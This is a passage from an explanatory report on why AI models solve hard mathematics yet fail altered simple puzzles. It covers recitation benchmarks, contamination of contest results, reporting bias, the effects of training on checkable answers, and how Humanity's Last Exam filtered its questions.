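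*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of failure on a larger scale. Seventeen annotators collected simple problems from the internet, mostly brain-teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. The benchmark is in Chinese and has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2 hours 18 minutes. The altered version changes one Chinese character so that the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

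Scores on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points when the problems were altered. Reasoning at length raised scores on the originals but gave no clear advantage on the altered versions. Part of the drop occurs because the annotators chose originals that leading models could already solve, but that selection is unlikely to account for most of it.

A model might also treat the altered condition as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The average gap shrank by only five points. OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on the altered problems, but DeepSeek R1 only went from 23% to 26%. The instruction also made some answers pedantic. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and some replies to a question about whether a game was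 fair included the objection that "fair" had no definition.

Problems with no solution were the hardest. Without help, none of the nine models in the main comparison recognised more than 14% of them as unsolvable. With the instruction and a worked example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, while DeepSeek R1 reached only 11%. Asking how many hours the cars will take to meet implies that they will meet. People accept such false premises too. In a 1981 experiment, many people answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

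The image problems give more direct evidence of recall. Many of the originals were famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored highest on the originals, at 91%, but got 18% on the altered pictures and questions. OpenAI's models often named the illusion, while Anthropic's usually did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on the originals and 34% on the altered versions. Recognising the illusion helped models answer the standard question but led them to overlook what had changed.

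### Making the problem easier

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of contest questions, in two ways. A "simple" change leaves the original method valid, while a "hard" change makes that method fail and requires more difficult mathematics. On the hard versions, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. These models may have kept using the old method, but the new problems were also harder, so the drop alone can't show how much recall contributed.

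*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making puzzles easier. It edits 97 well-known puzzles, changing as few words as possible to make the answer obvious, and calls the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

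They can't. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, the counts change like this:

(*P*, *Y*, *M*) → (*P* − 1, *Y* − 1, *M* + 2)

The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. So no meeting changes the remainder when any of the differences is divided by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is divisible by 3.

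The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all 47 end up maroon. o1 still calculated remainders, found that they did not rule out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and concluded that this was possible. The answer was right, but the argument was incomplete because the remainders don't show that any sequence of meetings produces that result. o1 had used the proof for the original puzzle and missed the one-line solution of pairing purple chameleons with yellow ones.

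The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Model | Well-known puzzles (Malek) | Made trivial (Malek) | Simple problems (Yan) | Condition changed (Yan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 72.9% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | – | – |
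| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | – | – |

Greater difficulty can't explain the drop on the unpuzzles. The models' answers also suggest recall. Annotators found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers. Of those, 31 were wrong answers that almost exactly repeated the original puzzle's solution. For o1, the figures were 38 and 22.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into fans of three football clubs who switch allegiance when they meet. All nine models tested did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The new setting would not have helped if the models couldn't do the reasoning, so this is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes some of the failures. It doesn't explain all of them, since o1 reached only 59% in the new setting, compared with 77% on the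 original versions of the same 64 puzzles. Models also drafted the rewritten versions, which may have made the wording easier for other models to follow.

### Newer studies of altered problems

Some small models change their answers when a problem's wording changes but the mathematics stays the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaced names and rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars" in GSM8K problems. These edits changed the answers of three widely used small models on 29% to 45% of the problems, and changes to number formats had a larger effect than changes to names. The worst affected model, Mistral-7B, dates from 2023, so the result has little bearing on frontier models.

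*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also changes only how a problem is presented, not the mathematics. It points out that new numbers change a problem's constraints, so they can make it harder as well as less familiar, as the fraction 2/7 did in the juggler problem.

Another approach is to reverse a known problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the problem's numbers, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Suppose the original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 260 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The reversed problem says that they meet after two hours and asks for the second car's speed. The facts are the same, but the model has to work in the opposite direction. The method can generate any number of problems with known answers, and the paper also proposes training models on them. If developers do that, success on reversed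 problems will become weaker evidence against recall, because models will already be familiar with that type of problem.

Success on altered problems does not always indicate step-by-step reasoning either. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to write down intermediate results at set intervals. Those trained with long intervals withstood disturbances better, but their derivations and final answers differed in accuracy. The researchers found that neither skipping the disturbed steps nor silently correcting them explained this difference, and concluded that the models had fallen back on pattern recognition rather than step-by-step reasoning.

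### Contamination and newly set contests

Problems and solutions from an AIME contest may be posted online and end up in the training data of later models. The cleanest way to limit this contamination is to test existing models on newly set problems. *MathArena*, which does this for several mathematics contests, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, but also impressive results on harder contests held after the models' release.

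The 2025 AIME took place in February, shortly after the release of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. In the project's tests, o3-mini at high effort solved about 87% of the new problems, the same share that OpenAI reported for the 2024 papers. DeepSeek R1 solved 70%, down from the 80% that DeepSeek reported for 2024. The ten-point drop is only three problems, so it could be chance, but some contamination of the older papers could also explain it. Either way, both models solved most of a contest that they could not have been trained on.

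However, some new contest problems match older ones. After the first 2025 AIME paper, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched for earlier versions of its problems and found a Quora question asking in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. This is the opening AIME problem about 17 and 97, with the first step already done. Testing models on the day of a contest ensures that they haven't seen the official solutions, but they may still have seen older problems that happen to be the same.

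Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* lists six models' results, dated 17 February, on the first 2026 paper, less than two weeks after the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 90.6%, with four Chinese models in between. Wizwand collects scores from elsewhere, so the exact figures warrant some caution. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both came out in November 2025, so their developers could not have trained them on problems from the following February.

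By comparison, the three best scores in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* are between 97% and 99%, all for models released well after the contest, which may have seen its problems in training. Such contamination may explain part of the difference from the 2026 results, but so may better models or slightly easier problems, since one problem on a 15-problem paper is worth 6.7 points. At most, contamination explains the last few points. It can't explain scores above 90% on a new paper, though recalled methods still might, because AIME problems often combine standard techniques.

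### Research mathematics

Success on FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder to explain as recall of familiar methods. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems from their own research, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. The current version has 43 problems, 41 of them private. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers out of 41. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025.

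OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, so contamination is a concern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but leaked solutions would have helped with the problems OpenAI could see, not the others. GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had never seen.

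FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee the intended reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Earlier models used unintended numerical shortcuts to solve two problems written by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. GPT-6 Astra later solved another of Pantone's problems, the last unsolved one in Tier 4. This time he found the solution close to his own, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

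Unsolved problems are an even stronger test, since there is no answer to recall. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300.

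GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample and proved another, taking about 15 hours on each. With larger budgets, it solved three more. It solved one of the five problems in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved each of two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. Having to write proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

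GPT-6 Astra also helped with a famous question about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI then published a proof, produced with the model's help, that lowered it to 186. The improved bound may rely heavily on existing techniques, but the model can't have copied the result.

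In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the day after the announcement.

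MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can contribute to a mathematician's work, while the Erdős results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

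None of these results can have come from recalling a known answer. They also show that recall can't fully explain how models do mathematics. Mathematicians had tried the usual methods on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a model that could only match a problem to a type and apply the standard method would have had little to add. Models probably do combine known techniques in new ways, but so do most mathematicians, and this looser version of the recall hypothesis no longer predicts failure on unfamiliar problems.

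### How recall and real problem-solving coexist

Models can solve research problems and still fail altered puzzles because the research setting helps them catch a bad first idea. A model working on an Erdős problem has hours to spend, and Lean rejects any invalid proof. If the model starts with a familiar method that fails, it loses some time and money and can try something else. On the river-crossing question, nothing signals an error. The seven-crossing schedule looks complete, so the model gives its first idea as the answer.

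People with real ability can also rely too much on a familiar method. In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then using it to fill the first once and the third twice. After several problems of this type, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The same routine works, but a much simpler method is to fill the first jar and use it to fill the third. Most people who had practised the long routine kept using it. Many then failed on a problem that only the short method could solve, although people without the practice found it easy.

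Luchins's participants could obviously subtract 3 from 23. Similarly, the models that did better when football fans replaced the chameleons could do some of the reasoning they had failed to use. The recall hypothesis therefore survives only as a claim about when models go wrong. A strong resemblance to a well-known problem can stop them from noticing that the problem they were given is easier.

This weakness has probably become less common. The unpuzzle scores date from 2025, and even then they ranged from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 74.2% for o3. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% overall on SimpleBench, which includes altered riddles such as the one about the two lying sisters. That score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors come from recalled solutions, since many SimpleBench questions aren't based on famous puzzles.

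## How does training leave gaps in everyday knowledge?

A model can also fail an easy problem that resembles no famous puzzle, because its training included too few easy problems. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) deliberately produced this failure by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order from 1 to 15.

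### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of tokens. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the next tile to slide, and a full stop marks the end. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and the full stop. Bhatia picked a million random starting boards, and a "teacher" program wrote a solution to each. The model then learned to predict the next token in these strings, just as larger models first learn to predict ordinary text.

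The trained model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it made exactly the teacher's moves, and on two others it found a different solution. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion (16!/2) possible boards, and the training data started from only about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to produce a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

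Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The expected number of such easy boards among a million random ones is

10⁶ × 1/(3 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.33

so there was about a 72% chance that the training data contained none at all. Yet every one of the million solutions passes through a board that is one move from solved, just before the full stop. The model had therefore seen a correct last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It had learned to continue the teacher's solutions, which on a scrambled board amounts to solving the puzzle.

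Bhatia's model was trained on nothing else, whereas a frontier model's training data include a huge number of simple tasks. The experiment shows that missing easy cases can produce this kind of failure, but not that they cause any particular mistake in a commercial model. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix the puzzle solver, but developers of general models first have to notice which easy cases are missing.

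### Obvious facts that people don't write down

Ordinary text also leaves out easy cases. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described "reporting bias", the tendency of people to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Roughly,

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × chance that someone mentions it

In the text that Gordon and Van Durme counted, "murdered" appeared more often than "blinked". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two more of their examples: writers seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports cover plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

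*The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces reporting bias to Grice's principle that speakers say only as much as the listener needs. It also compares the colours that texts give objects with the colours people say they have. On all but one measure, text matched people's judgements better for objects that come in several colours than for objects with one typical colour. Reporting bias predicts this result, because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow.

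A model that simply copied these frequencies would misrepresent the world, as early language models did. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that found small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the bias. When Liu and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, the results suggested that size alone can overcome some forms of the bias.

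*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that language models had only partly learned which events are likely. They nearly always rated a teacher buying a laptop as more probable than a laptop buying a teacher, but they were less consistent when both events were possible and one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. The paper notes that reporting bias affects people too. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information they get from what sighted people say.

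By 2026, reporting bias could not be the main reason for the best models' mistakes. If the models had not learned obvious facts, they would constantly fail everyday questions, but they rarely miss the elementary prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Text also contains much indirect evidence of obvious facts. Few people write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but many write about queuing there in their cars or finding a scratch when they drove out.

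Reporting bias may still matter because people rarely *ask* about the obvious. Drivers don't ask an online forum whether to take the car to the car wash, so the training text contains few examples of that question with a sensible answer, but many discussions of whether a short trip is worth driving. This resembles the gap in Bhatia's data, where the final move was always present but never came first. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody outside the companies can count how often such questions appear in a frontier model's training data.

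### Common answers and rare ones

Training on text also makes common answers easier to produce than rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained to predict each word from the ones before it (autoregression) would do better when the task is common or the right answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

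| Task | What varied | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

The ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

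GPT-4 made a similar mistake in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, to get 622.4. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Bayes' rule shows how the likelihood of an answer can affect a task with only one right solution:

*P*(answer | request) ∝ *P*(request | answer) × *P*(answer)

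For a cipher, the first factor on the right measures how well a sentence fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common the sentence is. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so the second factor would not matter. But if a model decodes imperfectly, the right sentence might fit only 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is also 100 times more common, the model will favour the wrong sentence by five to one.

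Reasoning reduced this effect in o1 but did not eliminate it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did far better than the earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it was right 99.9% of the time at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with the letter *i*, it did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

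These tasks are artificial. In daily life the common answer is usually right, so a preference for common answers should help with most everyday questions and hurt only when some detail makes the usual answer wrong. The advice to walk to the car wash fits this pattern. The o1-preview results date from 2024, though, and the effect may be much smaller in newer models.

Tokens cause a different kind of error. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each one. Those numbers don't show that the word has three *r*s. To count them, the model must have learned from other text how each token is spelled, but people seldom write out the letters of ordinary words. The task is much easier for people, who can see the letters on the page.

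Tokens don't explain every counting error. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. It worked from tokens both times, but 30 is much more common in text than 29. A model that reasons before answering can avoid much of the problem by spelling the word out, which usually gives each letter its own token. Letter counting is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can reason about everyday situations.

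### Training on answers that a program can check

After learning to predict text, most frontier models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a score determines which attempts become more likely in future. In mathematics, the score can be very simple:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2025), described it as the major new stage of training that year. AIME problems suit this method well because their answers are whole numbers. It is harder to apply to a task like writing a letter of condolence, because no simple program can check for tact.

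Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that this difference drives the uneven progress of AI. A model can practise a task if it can restart after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Mathematics and code meet these conditions, so models improve at them quickly and may overtake experts. Progress is slower on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy applied the argument to the car wash question in a 2026 talk.

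The line between what a program can and can't check is less clear than this suggests. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes an AI-written biography of the programmer Tim Bray, which contained many subtle errors that only he would notice. Each fact had a right answer, but checking it would have meant asking him. The car wash question poses the opposite problem for Karpathy's argument, because a program can check "drive" as easily as a number. If models had not practised such questions, it was because developers had not thought to include them.

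Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more emphasis on developers' choice of training tasks in a November 2025 interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He wondered why models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, and that developers who want good benchmark scores at launch may design training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to.

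Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thought models were a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. The comparison explains uneven ability only if models are poor at applying what they learn to new kinds of task, and Sutskever said they generalise "dramatically worse than people".

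Everyday comparisons between AI products are weak evidence for either account. Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which got simple questions wrong, with an OpenAI coding model that could reorganise a large program in an hour. But Willison points out that the voice mode ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o, so the contrast was partly between an old model and a new one.

Experiments that test whether mathematical training carries over to other tasks are more informative. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning based on whether its answers were correct, and the other was trained to imitate full solutions written by a stronger model. The table shows their scores on two mathematics contests and three other tests, including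 MC-TACO, which tests everyday knowledge about time, such as how long events usually last.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| MC-TACO (everyday time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

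Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone slightly improved the model's everyday knowledge, while imitation seemed to destroy much of it. However, the 2.3% on HaluEval is suspiciously low, because the test consists of yes-or-no questions and guessing should score about 50%. The model had probably stopped answering in the format the scoring program required, and the same problem may have lowered its MC-TACO score. A copy trained to imitate shorter solutions, written without extended reasoning, scored 66.1% on MC-TACO, almost as high as before training. Answer format could also explain some of the gain from reinforcement learning.

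Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared mathematics training with training on open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy received contest problems, and a program checked its answers. Another received ordinary requests, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored its replies. Mathematics training raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of contest problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%, and conversation training raised it to 79.2%.

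Training on mathematics, where answers can be checked, improved the model's conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation itself. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares replies to open-ended requests, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons. Mathematics training raised this to 29.9% and conversation training to 61.2%. Another model judged the replies, and the test doesn't measure common sense directly.

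In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training a model in one of four domains (mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning) improved its performance in another in nine of the 12 combinations. Mathematics transferred best to the other domains, and general reasoning gained from training in any of them. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained only on games improved at algebra by 21.8%, even though they had done poorly at the games.

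Such gains don't always come from better reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two problems, each with a single best solution. One was about scheduling activities. Scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial shortcuts. A shortcut that works for scheduling may be useless for a question about moving a couch.

Some training changes how models interpret everyday language. If someone says that some of the guests have left, listeners usually assume that others are still there, although the sentence would be literally true if everyone had gone. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often models interpret "some" as "some but not all". The open model OLMo-3 did so 75.6% of the time before further training and 39.7% after it had learned to imitate reasoning. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the figure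 was 78.2%. In another model family, Tülu-3, the rate dropped after training on human preferences, while a third model interpreted "some" less literally after learning to imitate reasoning.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that practicing mathematics makes models lose common sense. Training on problems with checkable answers usually improves other skills a little, and the clearest losses came with other kinds of training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a modest loss of commonsense and factual knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model, but the model had gone through four stages of training, including imitation and training on human preferences. A gap can still open if mathematics improves much faster than everyday reasoning, as Karpathy argues. The experiments also used much smaller models than frontier models,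 which developers train with a mix of many methods.

### Having a fact and using it

A model that has learned an everyday fact still faces the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room with the bomb still on it. It had the information that the bomb was there but failed to work out what that meant for its plan. A second robot, built to check every consequence of its actions, is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off, such as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls.

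Dennett's second robot fails because almost everything it could work out is irrelevant. A program that knows *n* facts has 2ⁿ combinations to consider, more than a million with only 20 facts. People somehow consider the few that matter without looking through the rest. A language model has no separate step for searching its facts either. The words of the request influence which facts affect the next token, so a fact that the request doesn't bring up may have no effect.

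*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates the two kinds of learning experimentally. All the models were trained on the same plain statements about the capitals of countries, but some had first been trained to answer certain forms of request using different facts. These models were much better at retrieving the new capitals when asked in those forms, even if the earlier training had been about currencies or had used wrong answers. Their ability to respond to a kind of request carried over to facts they learned later.

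This result may help explain why everyday performance has improved so quickly. If practice with one set of questions makes other facts easier to retrieve, developers don't have to teach every obvious fact again. But the experiment covers only the easier part of the problem. A question about a country's capital asks directly for the fact the model needs, while the car wash question doesn't mention that the car has to be there.

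Models sometimes fail even after identifying the relevant fact. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that contained a false premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 replies from seven reasoning models (21%), the model identified the false premise in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its final answer. Some of the wrong answers to the car wash question had the same flaw. The models may have been following the request as written, in which case better retrieval would not help.

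People also fail to use what they have just learned. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave participants a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only about a fifth of participants found it without a hint, but about nine in ten did when told that the story might help.

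### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured a related gap, between defining a concept and applying it. They named it after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to look impressive. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the error.

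Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a short set of well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can reveal whether a person understands it. Under this assumption, a person who answers every keystone question correctly will also correctly judge what counts as a valid use of the concept in every other case. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but misjudges at least one other use of the concept.

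The main experiment used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write examples that met given conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall failure rates were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing.

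The researchers doubled the error rate for judging so that guessing, which would be right half the time, would score 1. The models misjudged about 27% of the examples, half the reported figure. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three figures, but the paper describes doubling only the one for judging.

The same post makes a better criticism when it points out that the study has no human baseline, though its author guesses that people would fail less often than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it in an exam. For the psychology questions, experts had to decide which biases appeared in 40 Reddit posts about whether the writer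 was overreacting, and reasonable people could disagree about some of those judgments.

Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding. The researchers therefore also required models to judge several examples correctly before counting them as having passed. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further examples, so the gap is not entirely due to accepting a definition as proof of understanding.

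In another test, the researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation which of the two it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did much better, scoring 0.04 and 0.03. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models represent the same concept in conflicting ways, but R1's results don't fit that explanation well. Its answers were almost always consistent, yet it misjudged about 23% of the examples in the main experiment. Those errors must come mostly from consistently applying a wrong version of the concept, or from examples whose official answers are debatable.

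## How were the hard and the simple questions chosen?

The choice of questions affects a score in several ways, and doubtful official answers are one of them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Humanity's First Exam (HFE) and SimpleBench consist of questions that models had failed or that the writers expected them to fail. HLE is therefore not a representative sample of expert knowledge, and neither HFE nor SimpleBench is a representative sample of everyday questions. AIME's organisers, by contrast, write its problems for students.

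### How Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions

The organisers of HLE offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. As *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains, contributors first had to try each question on several frontier models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of options.

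Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, which left about 6,000 candidates, and organisers and experts chose the final set from these. An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* describes 3,000 questions. By April 2025 the organisers had settled on 2,500, after removing questions with errors, which readers had reported for a reward, and questions that were easy to look up. To find the easily searched questions, they picked out those that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, then checked each one by hand, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They also keep a private set, which they can use to check whether a model has merely learned the public questions.

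Fewer than one attempt in five got past the models. In most of the others, at least one model presumably gave the right answer, so models could already answer much of what experts first thought to ask. (The attempts probably include reworked versions of the same question and some easy trial questions.)

### Retesting a model on questions it has failed

Suppose that a model always fails 400 of 1,000 questions and gets each of the other 600 right half the time. Its true score is 30%. A filter that runs the model once keeps the 400 questions it always fails and about 300 of the others. The model has scored zero on these 700 questions, because the filter removed everything it got right. On a second run it gets about half of the 300 right:

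150 / 700 ≈ 21%

The filter kept the questions that the model had gotten wrong by chance, so the model did better on them the second time without having improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

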